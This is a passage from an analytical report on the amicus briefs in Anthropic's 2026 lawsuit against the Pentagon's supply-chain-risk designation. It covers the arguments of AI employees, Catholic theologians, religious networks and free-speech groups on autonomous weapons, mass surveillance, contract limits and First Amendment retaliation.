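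Human soldiers make mistakes too, so these weaknesses alone don't prove that a person must stay in control. The employees would also need to show that a person working with the machine does better than the machine alone. That is likely when the person has time to look at the evidence, and much less likely when someone approves a long list of targets in a few minutes. Evidence can show how reliable models are, but how many errors to tolerate in war and whether human control is worth a slower response are matters of judgment.

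The employees were describing the AI systems of March 2026. Models have become much more capable since, which weakens any argument based on what they could not do then. However, most of the progress has been on tasks such as programming and mathematics, where a model can check its work and try again, which it cannot do with a missile strike. Armed forces seldom publish tests of their targeting systems, and progress on other tasks does not show that a model can now be trusted to select targets. It does mean that anyone repeating the employees' claim needs current evidence for it.

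*OpenAI, Google Workers Back Anthropic In DOD Usage Feud* (Briseño, 2026) reported that the employees repeated their argument in Washington in April and again in June, when they told the San Francisco court that lethal weapons operating without human oversight pose several risks.

### Surveillance using scattered data

The employees' argument about surveillance concerns information that already exists. A phone's location history may be with a data broker, license plate records with the police, purchases with a bank, and opinions on social media. Each collection reveals a little about a person, but combined they can show where someone worships, whom they meet and how they vote.

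Until recently, the work needed to combine such records protected most people. If an analyst needed one working day to assemble a profile, profiling 300 million Americans would take more than a million analysts a full year. No government could do that, so lawmakers had little reason to forbid it. An AI model can read messy text, match records that spell the same name differently, and write a summary in minutes, and many copies can run at once.

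The argument about surveillance does not depend on battlefield evidence, because businesses already use AI models to extract facts from documents and match records, and surveillance would use the same abilities. Models make errors, and a false match could put an innocent person under suspicion, but a government willing to tolerate such errors could still build a surveillance system.

More reliable models weaken the brief's objection to autonomous weapons, at least as the employees stated it. But they also make mass surveillance cheaper and more thorough, so the employees' concern about it has become more pressing since March.

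Their conclusion that AI "should not be available" for mass surveillance is a moral and political judgment, though a widely shared one. Even the Pentagon did not openly defend mass surveillance. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) reported that the Pentagon considered it illegal and had no plans to use OpenAI's models for it.

Officials may not regard it as surveillance when an agency buys location data from a broker and has an AI model search it. On 2 March OpenAI and the Pentagon added a clause to their contract that covers commercially bought personal information. The clause would have added little if the law already plainly forbade such use, so it gives the employees' argument some support. ACLU and CDT (2026), two civil liberties groups, argued at greater length in Washington that existing law has not kept up with the use of AI on government-held data, though neither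 group is a neutral observer.

### Contract terms as a substitute for law

The employees argued that a private company should set these limits because, without public law, a developer's contractual and technical limits are a "vital safeguard" against misuse (Zeff, 2026, *OpenAI and Google Workers File Amicus Brief in Support of Anthropic*).

A contract term gives the seller grounds to complain or end the contract if the buyer breaks it. A technical limit operates while the model is in use, for example through training that makes the model refuse a request or a filter that blocks it. Anthropic had only contract terms, so the safeguard depended mostly on the Pentagon honoring them.

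A supplier's limits also apply only to its own product. In 2018, after employees objected to Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage, Google declined to renew its contract. Amazon and Microsoft took over the work, according to *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (Nolan, 2026). Similarly, Anthropic's refusal in 2026 could not stop the Pentagon from using another company's model in ways that Anthropic opposed.

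Another objection is that voters elected the government, not Anthropic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said it was "bad for society" for companies to abandon democratic norms because they dislike who is in power. The employees would presumably reply that they were defending a stopgap until Congress acts. A stopgap is reasonable for a new technology, but Congress may also have left a practice legal on purpose, and a company can't easily tell whether it did.

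Altman's objection supports the Pentagon's freedom to refuse Anthropic's terms, but it does not justify penalizing Anthropic for offering them. The rest of the employees' brief was about that penalty.

### The contract the Pentagon could have canceled

The employees called the designation reckless. According to Lima-Strong and Hendrix's summary, they argued that the Pentagon could simply have canceled Anthropic's contract and found another AI company to work with.

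This point bears directly on section 3252's test of less intrusive measures. The timing also helped the employees' argument, because OpenAI reached its agreement within hours of Anthropic's talks breaking down, which showed that the Pentagon had another supplier.

Cancellation would not have done everything the designation did, however. For example, it would have left Claude inside Microsoft's products for the Pentagon. An official who believed that Anthropic might sabotage its model would have wanted it out of those products too. The argument is therefore strongest if the Pentagon's real complaint was about contract terms. In August Lin concluded that the government had wanted to make a "public example" of the company (Huamani, 2026, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*).

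The employees also warned that the punishment would "chill open deliberation in our field about the risks and benefits" of AI. AI companies know more than outsiders do about the flaws in their products. If a company admits that its model is too unreliable for a particular military use, refuses to sell it for that use, and then loses business across the economy, other companies will learn to keep quiet about their own models' flaws. The government would then hear less about the dangers of technology it is buying.

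The visible evidence is mixed, but employees kept speaking out. By 27 February, the day the president and Hegseth issued their directives, more than 200 people at the two companies had signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's limits. Nolan reported nearly 900 signatures by 10 March, and TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* later put the total at nearly a thousand.

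But the threat was to companies, and their silence would be hard to observe. A company might not publish a test that its model failed, or might leave a limit out of a draft contract, without announcing it. The threat could explain why Google later accepted the Pentagon's terms, but a wish to win the Pentagon's business would explain it equally well.

The employees' claim that the punishment would "undoubtedly" affect American competitiveness in AI was weaker. It was a forecast, and the signatories had no special expertise in economics. By August, Huamani reported, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, so the designation had not crippled it. But Lin's injunction had by then suspended part of the government's action for months, which makes the forecast difficult to test.

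### What employees had asked of their own companies

The brief followed two weeks of protest inside the companies. More than 100 Google AI employees wrote to Dean, who had already voiced support for Anthropic's position, and asked that Google adopt the same two limits for its Gemini models. The open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", asked the leaders of both companies to "put aside their differences and stand together" in refusing to let the Pentagon use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing without human oversight. Early on, 175 Google employees and nearly 50 OpenAI employees had signed it, The Decoder reported.

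The title refers to a weakness in the companies' position. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) noted that the Pentagon was negotiating with Google and OpenAI at the same time. If all three developers refused, the Pentagon would have to compromise or settle for other models, but if one accepted, the Pentagon would get what it wanted and the others would lose the business.

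A coalition of unions and other groups representing employees of Google's parent Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft urged those companies to refuse as well, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle* (2026).

The letters asked for more than the brief did. They called on OpenAI and Google to reject the Pentagon's terms, whereas the brief asked a court to undo the punishment of their competitor, Anthropic. The court could do so without deciding what OpenAI or Google should sell. Employees could influence that decision only by persuading their employers or threatening to leave.

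### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI announced its Pentagon deal the evening Anthropic's talks collapsed. It said it shared Anthropic's two limits and added a third, against using its models for high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. It told the government that Anthropic should not be designated a supply chain risk, and asked the Pentagon to offer every AI company the same terms. Altman called the designation "a very bad decision" and later admitted the timing of OpenAI's own deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy", Gizmodo reported. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called OpenAI's approach "safety theater".

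The contract lets the Pentagon use OpenAI's models for "all lawful purposes", but the models may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. If none of these requires human control over a particular weapon, the clause does not forbid the models from directing it. Anthropic's restriction would have applied whether or not human control was required.

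OpenAI said the contract refers to the laws and policies of early 2026, so that later changes could not loosen the limits. The clauses it published only partly support this. They give the date of one Pentagon directive, the 2023 rules on autonomous weapons, but mention "law, regulation, or Department policy" without a date.

An amendment on 2 March made the contract's surveillance terms stricter. It prohibits intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including with purchased data. The Pentagon also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement to use OpenAI's services. Because the new wording covers "deliberate" tracking, a search aimed at foreigners that also collected data on many Americans might not violate it.

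OpenAI has a better case on technical limits. It runs the models on its own cloud service, uses filters it can update, and has engineers with security clearances working alongside the Pentagon, so it should be able to see some misuse that Anthropic could not have seen. This arrangement is close to the combination of contractual and technical limits that the employees called a vital safeguard.

OpenAI overstated one of these protections. It argued that a cloud-only contract rules out fully autonomous weapons because they need a model running on the weapon. A drone that has lost its radio link does need one, but a model in a data center could choose a target and send the coordinates to a weapon that remains connected. Preventing this depends on the filters, the staff and the contract.

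Outsiders cannot check how well any of it works. The Intercept (2026) told readers not to expect proof that OpenAI had secured what Anthropic could not. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's hardware and robotics work, resigned over the deal, saying that the limits on surveillance and lethal autonomy "deserved more deliberation than they got". OpenAI (2026) repeated its three limits in a June statement published by Amnesty International.

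### Google's agreement

Google took longer to sign a deal allowing its AI in classified military work. On 22 April, the group that included Google's chief scientist filed its brief in Washington. On 27 April, more than 560 employees asked Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse classified military work. "As people working on AI," they wrote, "we know that these systems can centralize power" and make mistakes, according to Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026). Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026) cites a person familiar with the deal as saying that Google signed at 4 p.m. that day.

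Much less is public about Google's contract than about OpenAI's. The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon* passed on a report that the contract allows "any lawful government purpose" and lacks the restrictions Anthropic had insisted on. *Google and Pentagon reportedly agree on deal* (Weatherbed, 2026) reported that Google apparently cannot veto how the government uses its models. Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal* (2026) quoted a Google spokesperson as saying the company believed that AI should not be used for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight". That statement does not bind the government or specify who decides what oversight is appropriate.

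| | Anthropic's position | OpenAI's agreement | Google's agreement, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| General permission | Most uses | All lawful purposes | Any lawful government purpose |
| Autonomous weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | No independent control of weapons where existing rules require a human | No known contractual ban |
| Surveillance of Americans | No mass surveillance | No intentional domestic surveillance, including with purchased data | No known contractual ban |
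| Company's own control | No technical enforcement | Cloud only, with filters and cleared staff | Apparently no veto over uses |

Employee protest had worked at Google in 2018, and Fortune (2026) compared the two episodes. One likely reason for the different outcome is that OpenAI and Elon Musk's company xAI had already accepted similar terms, so Google would have lost the work by refusing, without denying the Pentagon anything. On 1 May the Pentagon listed Google among eight companies with agreements for AI on classified networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026). By then Anthropic's two restrictions were unlikely to become an industry standard through contracts alone.

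Some Google employees left. Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, had tried to stop the deal from inside. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, he recalled senior managers insisting that Google would not give in. *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass’* (Collins, 2026) reported in June that a Google director had also left over the military contracts.

Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at DeepMind, resigned in October over the company's current military contracts (Biddle, 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*). She also objected to Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion cloud computing deal that Google and Amazon made with Israel in 2021. *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) credits her with helping to force Google to reverse its position on gagging former staff. The employees'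 brief had warned that government punishment would stop AI researchers from speaking openly, and restrictions imposed by their own employers could have the same effect.

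## Catholic theologians and other religious groups

Fourteen Catholic scholars supported Anthropic in both courts. They considered autonomous weapons immoral even if the weapons never made a mistake, because they believed a human being must make the decision to kill. Their position went further than Anthropic's, since the company had not ruled out autonomous weapons in the future. The OpenAI and Google employees made a different argument, that the AI models of 2026 were too unreliable to choose targets.

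Two other religious groups supported Anthropic in Washington in April. The Faith Family Technology Network, whose experts come from five religions, filed its own brief, and the Interfaith Center on Corporate Responsibility joined the investors' brief. The Catholic brief makes the most purely moral argument in either case. That creates a difficulty the business briefs did not have, because judges don't rule on Catholic teaching, and a government may still be entitled to penalize a company for refusing to do something immoral.

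### Fourteen scholars speaking for themselves

Charles Camosy, a moral theologian, organized the brief. In an interview, The Catholic University of America's *Autonomous Weapons vs. Moral Agents*, Camosy said that the weapons question drew him to the case and that he wrote to colleagues to find out whether they agreed. The group's Washington brief, by the Catholic Moral Theologians and Ethicists (2026), credits the main part to four people:

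- Camosy, of the Catholic University of America
- Joseph Vukov, a philosopher at Loyola University Chicago
- Brian Patrick Green, who teaches ethics to engineers at Santa Clara University
- Brian J.A. Boyd, a moral theologian affiliated with a Catholic research institute at the University of Southern California

The other ten only signed. The list of signatories differed slightly between the two courts. Crux's *Prominent Catholic thinkers pen brief for embattled AI giant Anthropic* (2026) includes Michael Griffin among the signatories in San Francisco on 13 March, but the Washington brief of 16 March has Thomas Berg instead.

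The scholars wrote as individuals and said they did not speak for the Catholic Church. No bishops' conference or Vatican office joined them. They denied any "general partiality to Anthropic" and said many of them disagreed about AI's potential benefits. Boyd told Crux that Anthropic was an "imperfect corporation" that deserved support on this occasion.

Green had a closer connection to the company. He had reviewed the constitution Anthropic wrote for Claude, a statement of the values it wants the model to have, according to the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *The Priest Inside Anthropic’s A.I*. The theologians' brief describes Anthropic's use of such principles favorably and traces the two restrictions to them, but its biography of Green doesn't mention his review. The theologians did certify that only they and their lawyers had written or paid for the brief. Green's review gives readers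 some reason to discount his praise of Anthropic, but it doesn't affect whether the moral argument is sound.

Anthropic had been seeking advice from religious thinkers. Green told Scientific American, in *The pope is warning about AI*, that the company "realized that they needed help" from them. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that some advocates of AI regulation were skeptical when Anthropic and OpenAI met religious groups at a roundtable.

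### Surveillance, privacy and local government

The scholars' case against mass surveillance starts from human dignity, the belief that every person has a worth others must respect. They also called dignity "relational", because people live through their relationships and need to speak freely within them. A government that takes private communications and uses them for its own ends, they argued, damages those relationships and treats people as objects and their friendships and marriages as sources of data.

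The theologians derived a right to privacy from human dignity. They cited the Catechism, the Church's official summary of its teaching, under which people do not have to reveal the truth to someone who has no right to know it. They added that privacy is "not an absolute right" in Catholic teaching, which allows for police investigations, for example.

The scholars did not give the test needed to decide when exceptions to the right apply. They wrote only that mass surveillance by the Pentagon "clearly oversteps" the limit. The Catechism's rule suggests a possible test. An investigator with evidence against someone may have a right to know certain things about that person, but an agency that collects information about everyone lacks such evidence against almost all the people in its files.

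But the argument fits private messages better than it fits the scattered records that worried Anthropic and the AI employees. Someone who carries a phone past a church has not confided in anybody, even if a broker later sells a record of it.

The scholars' second principle, subsidiarity, deals with this better. Pope Pius XI set it out in a 1931 encyclical (a major papal letter). It holds that the smallest and most local competent body should handle a matter, so families, towns and states come before national government. Mass surveillance gives a distant authority the power to monitor and judge people whose circumstances it doesn't understand. The scholars warned that it would weaken local police and state governments, trap individuals in an AI-driven bureaucracy, and could lead toward totalitarianism. This objection is about who holds the power, so it applies equally to intercepted messages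 and purchased records.

Subsidiarity also has limits as an argument against surveillance. It permits some national surveillance, because a town is not competent to find a foreign spy network. It also gives little reason to object if a city uses AI to watch all its own residents, so the scholars would have to base that objection on dignity again.

The scholars' argument from dignity supports a wider ban than the one Anthropic wanted. Anthropic's restriction protected Americans from mass surveillance but let the Pentagon use Claude to analyze foreign intelligence. The scholars discussed only domestic surveillance, but Catholic teaching holds that all people have equal dignity, so their reasoning would make mass surveillance of foreigners hard to defend too.

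### Why a reliable weapon would still be wrong

On weapons, the scholars relied on the just war tradition, which Augustine, Thomas Aquinas and later theologians developed to decide when war is permissible and how armies may fight. The part about fighting is called *jus in bello*, Latin for "justice in war". It requires soldiers to spare noncombatants and to use only as much force as a legitimate military goal justifies. The scholars reasoned as follows:

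1. An act of killing in war is just only if it meets both requirements.
2. A human being must judge whether that particular act meets them.
3. These judgments take prudence, or practical wisdom about the situation, which is "not mere pattern matching".
4. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks its target without such a judgment.

It follows that no use of an autonomous weapon can be just. The scholars said they would oppose these weapons "even if shown to be perfectly reliable".

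A critic should question the second step. A commander who sends out autonomous drones has also made a judgment about the area, the likely targets and the risk to civilians, and the scholars did not explain why that isn't enough. They could reply that a commander who launches drones at noon can't judge an attack one of them makes at three o'clock on a building the commander has never seen. This is a good answer for a weapon that searches for targets for hours, but it is less convincing for a missile that picks out a warship on the open sea a minute after launch.

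Pentagon policy also requires human judgment, but only at "appropriate levels". Crux quoted a 2018 US government paper that called "appropriate" a flexible term whose meaning can vary with the weapon and the circumstances. The Pentagon could therefore accept most of the scholars' reasoning and still say that human judgment before launch is enough.

Their position could also lead to more deaths. If soldiers defending a town would kill 20 civilians by mistake and an autonomous system would kill ten, the scholars would still forbid the system. They would have to say it matters that a person answers for each killing, even when more people die as a result. Many people hold a similar view about criminal trials, and would want a human judge even if software convicted fewer innocent defendants. But someone who cares mainly about the number of deaths has no reason to accept this moral premise.

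The scholars also gave reasons that do not depend on Catholic doctrine, though they considered these less authoritative. They argued that autonomous weapons obscure who is responsible and speed up military decisions, perhaps until no person can take part. "Whom do you blame?" Vukov asked in Crux. One could blame the commander who chose to use the weapon, but blame is harder to assign if nobody could have predicted the mistake.

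They also shared Anthropic's worry about current technology. They contrasted AI targeting with the standard set by Waymo, the self-driving car company, which they said expects its cars to be at least ten times safer than human drivers. They made the comparison only to show sympathy with Anthropic, since no safety record would have changed their own conclusion. Green expected this difference to matter eventually, telling Crux that the Church and Anthropic "may no longer agree" at some point, but "for now our visions align".

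### Vatican teaching before and after the brief

The Vatican has opposed autonomous weapons since at least 2013, and the scholars cited its statement from that year. They also cited a 2025 letter in which the US bishops called human control essential for "any weapon system", and the Vatican's request at a Geneva disarmament conference in February 2026 for a worldwide moratorium on autonomous weapons. Crux noted that Hegseth had told the armed forces in January to "more fully incorporate AI and Autonomy" into their planning.

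The theologians had less to cite on surveillance. Their most recent papal source was Pope Francis's 2023 appeal for a treaty to regulate AI, in which he warned of a "surveillance society".

Surprisingly, they left out *Antiqua et Nova*, the Vatican's long statement on AI from January 2025. Two Vatican departments issued it, and Vukov belongs to an AI research group that serves one of them. Brendan McGuire, a priest in Silicon Valley and former technology executive, made it central to his defense of Anthropic. McGuire (2026) quoted its warning that AI surveillance threatens "the boundaries of a person’s inner life". In the passage he relied on most, the Vatican condemned surveillance meant to exploit people, restrict their freedom or benefit a few at the expense of the many.

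That condemnation depends on the purpose of the surveillance, and an official could reply that a program to prevent terrorism benefits everybody. *Antiqua et Nova* therefore gives the scholars' position some support, but a critic could accept everything McGuire quoted and still defend some kinds of mass surveillance.

McGuire also cited Pope Leo XIV's message for the World Day of Peace in January 2026, in which Leo called letting machines make life-and-death decisions a "destructive betrayal" of humanist principles. McGuire went too far in calling Anthropic's two restrictions "moral absolutes", because Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons rested on what Claude could do at the time, as the scholars acknowledged in their brief.

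The most important Vatican statement came too late for the scholars to use in March or April. On 25 May, six days after the Washington judges heard oral argument, Leo released *Magnifica Humanitas*, his first encyclical. He wrote that it is "not permissible to entrust lethal or otherwise irreversible decisions to artificial systems". According to the US Conference of Catholic Bishops' explanation, *Magnifica Humanitas and Warfare in the Age of AI* (2026), Leo asked for a clear chain of human responsibility, human control over lethal force, and an international agreement to restrain the arms race. Human Rights Watch's *Vatican Urges Strict Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in War* (2026) said this built on the Church's long-held position.

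But Leo also wrote that just war theory, which people had too often used to justify "any kind of war", was "now outdated". Two months earlier, the scholars had based their main argument against autonomous weapons on that theory. Excerpts published by the Council of Centers on Jewish-Christian Relations (2026) make the disagreement look smaller. Leo kept the right to self-defense "in the strictest sense" and criticized using the theory to justify going to war, while the scholars had used its rules for conduct during a war. USCCB's *Encyclical* (2026) reported that the Trump administration had recently invoked the theory to defend the conflict in the Middle East.

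Leo's argument against autonomous weapons doesn't depend on the theory. He wrote that moral judgment "cannot be reduced to calculation", because it involves conscience, personal responsibility and recognizing the other as a person. This is very close to the scholars' third step, so the encyclical strengthened their conclusion but weakened the argument they chose for it.

At the launch, Leo said that some autonomous weapons were "practically beyond any human reach to govern them", according to The National's *Pope Leo calls for tighter AI regulation* (2026). Christopher Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, took part. Gulf News' *Pope urges ‘disarming’ of artificial intelligence in major manifesto* connected the encyclical with Anthropic's legal battle. Olah's presence shows that the Vatican was willing to appear with the company while it was suing the US government, but not that the Vatican took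 a side in the lawsuit.

### From a wrongful use to a wrongful punishment

If the scholars were right about both surveillance and weapons, Anthropic had a good reason to refuse, and perhaps a duty. They barely discussed the separate question of whether the government could blacklist the company for refusing, and they cited no statute or court decision. Their only conclusion about the designation was that Anthropic had acted as a "responsible and moral corporate citizen" and not as a threat to the supply chain.

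In his interview with The Catholic University of America, Camosy explained part of the argument by imagining a Catholic hospital with a federal contract. During renegotiation, the government demands that the hospital prescribe contraceptive pills for birth control, which Catholic teaching forbids. Camosy said the people running the hospital should refuse, because those who make or distribute a product remain partly responsible for how others use it.

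Camosy placed the responsibility on the people who run a corporation and work for it, and did not claim that the corporation itself has a conscience as a person does. He thought the people who built Claude had to answer for its use even after selling it, because they know its dangers best.

This explains why a supplier may refuse, but not what the government may do next. Most people would accept that the government could end the hospital's contract and find another provider, but far fewer would accept an order telling every other federal contractor to stop using the hospital. Such an order goes beyond getting the service elsewhere and punishes the hospital for refusing, whether the service is contraception or something else.

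To condemn the designation, then, the scholars needed a principle that limited punishment, such as a right to refuse without losing more than the contract. That principle would also protect companies that refused for mistaken reasons. Camosy left the question of legal protection to "lawyers and the courts".

The moral argument still had some legal use. Section 3252 concerns an adversary that might sabotage a military system. If a supplier openly refuses a particular use, for reasons found in a long ethical tradition, its refusal is poor evidence that it plans sabotage. But an official could fear that a company with strong moral convictions would interfere with its product during an operation it disapproved of. The scholars did not address this fear, and their praise for Anthropic's principles could have added to it.

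### Conscientious refusal

McGuire said the designation turned national security language "against conscience itself". Isaac Barnes May (2026), a fellow at Yale Law School, developed the comparison into a legal claim in *Conscientious Objection and Anthropic*. May thought Anthropic could be protected by the Religious Freedom Restoration Act, which requires the government to have an exceptionally strong justification for burdening someone's religious practice.

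May built the claim from four Supreme Court decisions. In *Burwell v. Hobby Lobby* (2014), the court let a craft store chain refuse on religious grounds to cover contraceptives in its employees' health insurance. A business can therefore make such a claim. In two Vietnam-era draft cases, *Seeger* and *Welsh*, the court recognized as conscientious objectors men who did not hold traditional religious beliefs. The last, *Thomas v. Review Board*, is the closest to Anthropic's case. A Jehovah's Witness left his factory job after his employer assigned him to make tank turrets, and the court treated his objection as religious.

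*Thomas* also helps distinguish the penalties Anthropic faced. Thomas gave up his job, and the dispute was over whether the state could also deny him unemployment benefits. Losing the Pentagon contract was like losing the job, while the designation was more like the denial of benefits because it further penalized the refusal. Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act resembled a military draft.

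The comparison with draft resisters is less exact, because Anthropic objected to certain uses of AI in war and willingly supported others. In *Gillette v. United States*, the Supreme Court refused to exempt men from the draft who opposed a particular war but not all wars. May replied that this limit does not apply under the religious freedom law, and that religious claims do not have to be perfectly consistent. He also noted that moral objections to one kind of weapon or tactic are common. In 1944 the Jesuit theologian John Ford accepted precision bombing but condemned the destruction of whole cities.

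May called the religious claim "just as strong as any involving speech", which is too generous. A family with shared beliefs owned Hobby Lobby, whereas Anthropic's owners, which include Google and Amazon, have no common creed. The company explained its position on weapons largely as a judgment about reliability, which a court might well treat as engineering advice rather than religious belief. Lin had already found that the free speech claim would probably succeed. May himself noted that a religious claim could make the company look "cult-like".

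Anthropic did not make one. Despite Amodei's public appeal to conscience, it sued over speech, fair procedure and the limits of the government's powers.

The comparison to a conscientious objector also assumes that the designation was a punishment rather than a precaution. An objector who leaves the army no longer affects its operations, but Claude was still running in military systems.

### The case for leaving it to elected officials

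The America First Policy Institute, which backed the government, argued that a private company should not be able to "dictate the terms of war" (O'Neill 2026, *AFPI files amicus brief supporting government authority in Anthropic case*). Altman had made a similar appeal to democracy. Crux's generally sympathetic report on the scholars also said that experts of all political persuasions agree that the government, not a contractor, decides how to restrict the technology it uses. It added the condition that the government must find "a willing partner".

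Catholic teaching gives this reply some support. The Catechism leaves the decision about whether a war is justified to those responsible for the common good, normally public officials. But it also tells governments to make fair provision for people who refuse to bear arms for reasons of conscience, so officials can have the authority to decide on a war without having the authority to make everyone take part.

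McGuire accepted that Congress "must ultimately set these guardrails" and, like the AI employees, defended Anthropic's limits as a stopgap. That defense is harder to apply to weapons than to surveillance because the Pentagon already had a policy on human judgment, though Anthropic and McGuire thought the existing limits inadequate.

The Pope and Anthropic also preferred public rules in the long run. PBS News reported in *Pope calls for robust regulation of AI in manifesto* that Leo called for "robust regulation". Wagman (2026) noted in *Pope and Anthropic Agree AI Companies Cannot Govern Alone* that Amodei did not think AI leaders like himself should decide the technology's future. The disagreement with the government's supporters was mostly about what a company may do before such rules exist, or when it considers them immoral.

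Catholic writers who defended the designation are hard to find. The National Catholic Reporter (2026) covered the scholars' brief and published McGuire's article. The more conservative National Catholic Register's *Anthropic’s Break With the Pentagon Ignites AI Ethics Debate* also described Anthropic's stand as echoing Vatican warnings. This doesn't show that Catholics in general agreed, because those who saw only a contract dispute had little reason to write about it in religious terms.

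Other Christians distrusted Anthropic without supporting the government. A critic quoted by Premier Christian News disliked what he called "cult-like language and behaviour" and said that AI companies were dividing Christians, but he also rejected the government's reasons for opposing Anthropic. The Institute for Family Studies' *Heaven Help Us* (2026) cited the dispute as a reason to give religious groups a role in AI policy.

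### A multifaith network and religious investors

The Faith Family Technology Network filed a brief supporting Anthropic on 22 April, only in the company's Washington case. The docket lists the brief at 3,530 words, compared with 2,605 for the final version of the Catholic scholars' brief, but does not summarize the network's arguments.

The network had explained its concern about AI a month earlier in a memo to the Justice Department's Religious Liberty Commission. In *Freedom of Religion or Belief (FoRB) in the AI age*, Brian Grim (2026) summarized the memo and said the network had more than 130 experts from Judaism, Christianity, Islam, Hinduism and Buddhism. They warned that AI can "track and infer deeply personal convictions", and that governments or companies could use this information to discriminate against believers or persecute them.

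The Catholic scholars had objected to surveillance because of the harm it does to any person, while the network's memo focused on religious people, especially members of minority faiths. For example, an agency with phone location records could list everyone who regularly attends a certain mosque. The memo's argument doesn't require a judge to accept any religion's teaching, because religious freedom is already a constitutional right.

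In the memo, however, the network also treated AI companies as a danger. It called AI systems "gatekeepers of speech and access" and worried that they would misread unfamiliar religious language and remove it from the internet. Someone with that fear could still support Anthropic's limit on surveillance, but would hesitate to let AI companies decide moral questions in general. Grim's summary does not cover weapons, which were the main reason Camosy organized the Catholic brief.

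The Interfaith Center on Corporate Responsibility filed with a group of investors rather than separately. It was not on their list in March but had joined them by 22 April. The investors relied on freedom of association, so the center, unlike the Catholic scholars, did not need to convince a judge that autonomous weapons or mass surveillance are wrong. The same argument would protect an investor who backed a company because it was eager to build autonomous weapons.

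## Free speech and civil liberties groups

Five free speech and technology groups argued in a joint brief that the First Amendment forbids the government to punish a company for its opinions. This would protect Anthropic even if it was wrong about surveillance and weapons. The Catholic scholars, by contrast, explained why Anthropic might refuse the Pentagon but offered no principle to limit how the government could respond.

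The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) told the Washington appeals court how much surveillance of Americans the law already permits. The American Federation of Government Employees (AFGE), a union, compared the government's treatment of Anthropic with its treatment of other opponents.

### Five groups and two claims

The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), known for defending students and professors, filed a joint brief supporting Anthropic with the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group; the libertarian Cato Institute; the technology industry group Chamber of Progress; and the First Amendment Lawyers Association. These groups often disagree about technology policy. Cato, for example, opposed the net neutrality rules that the EFF campaigned for. But all five regularly oppose government control of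 speech.

In March, FIRE and its partners made two claims that a court could accept or reject separately. They said the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its opinions, a claim that can rest entirely on what Anthropic's leaders said in public. They also said that by demanding that Anthropic remove limits on Claude, the Pentagon had tried to make the company express opinions it did not hold, which lawyers call compelled speech. To accept this second claim, a judge must treat the text an AI model produces as its developer's own expression.

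Anthropic relied on the safer claim, First Amendment retaliation. Clearinghouse lists it as one of five counts in the San Francisco complaint, with no separate count for compelled speech.

### The retaliation test

To prove First Amendment retaliation, a plaintiff has to show that

1. it said or did something that the First Amendment protects,
2. the government responded in a way that would deter a person of ordinary firmness from speaking again, and
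3. the government did so because of the protected speech.

Dario Amodei's public statement of 26 February is clearly protected speech, because it discussed how the government should use a powerful technology. In *Umbehr* (1996), which FIRE's group cited, the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protects government contractors from retaliation for their speech. A trash hauler in that case said he had lost his county contract for criticizing local officials. Courts still weigh a contractor's speech against the government's interests as a customer.

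Anthropic's refusal to accept the "all lawful uses" term is hard to classify as speech or conduct. The refusal reflected the company's opinions, but so does almost any refusal to sign a contract, and the government argued that it had responded to Anthropic's conduct in a negotiation.

Deterrence is the easiest part to prove. An unprecedented designation that frightened off customers would make most companies hesitate to speak. Anthropic kept criticizing the Pentagon, but the test is how an ordinary speaker would react.

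The groups compared the government's actions to those in *Backpage v. Dart* (2015), in which an Illinois sheriff had pressed credit card companies to stop serving a website that carried sex advertisements. The appeals court likened this to "killing a person by cutting off his oxygen supply rather than shooting him". The Hegseth directive also worked through other companies.

**Cause.** The groups relied heavily on what officials had said. Hegseth's post attacked Anthropic's "ideological whims" and promised a "more patriotic" replacement. Trump called the company "RADICAL" and "WOKE". (The groups wrote that Trump had endorsed Hegseth's decision, but the president's post came first.)

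In June, FIRE and its partners pointed out that Emil Michael, in the memorandum justifying the designation, had called Anthropic's public statements "openly hostile" and complained that the company had chosen to "publicly spat" with the Pentagon. Because these complaints appear in the official justification, they suggest that the publicity affected the decision. They are better evidence of this than insults on social media, since an official may insult a company there and still have a separate reason for acting against it.

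The timing helps the government, however. Hegseth issued his ultimatum over the contract term on 24 February, two days before Amodei's statement. If he meant it, he would have designated Anthropic even if the company had refused in a private email and never discussed the dispute in public.

The groups had two possible answers. First, Anthropic's views were already public by 24 February, partly because of Amodei's essay in January, so Hegseth may have made the threat with those views in mind. Second, the government did much more than it needed to replace a supplier, which suggests another motive. Lin made the second point when she granted the injunction in March, and the groups quoted her in June.

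How a court defines the protected speech affects how hard it is to prove that the speech caused the government's action. The First Amendment plainly covers Anthropic's public statements, but if the court counts only those, the government can argue that it would have acted without them. If the court also counts Anthropic's refusal, the cause is in little doubt, but the government can argue that the refusal was not speech. Lin accepted the retaliation claim, and the Washington judges rejected it.

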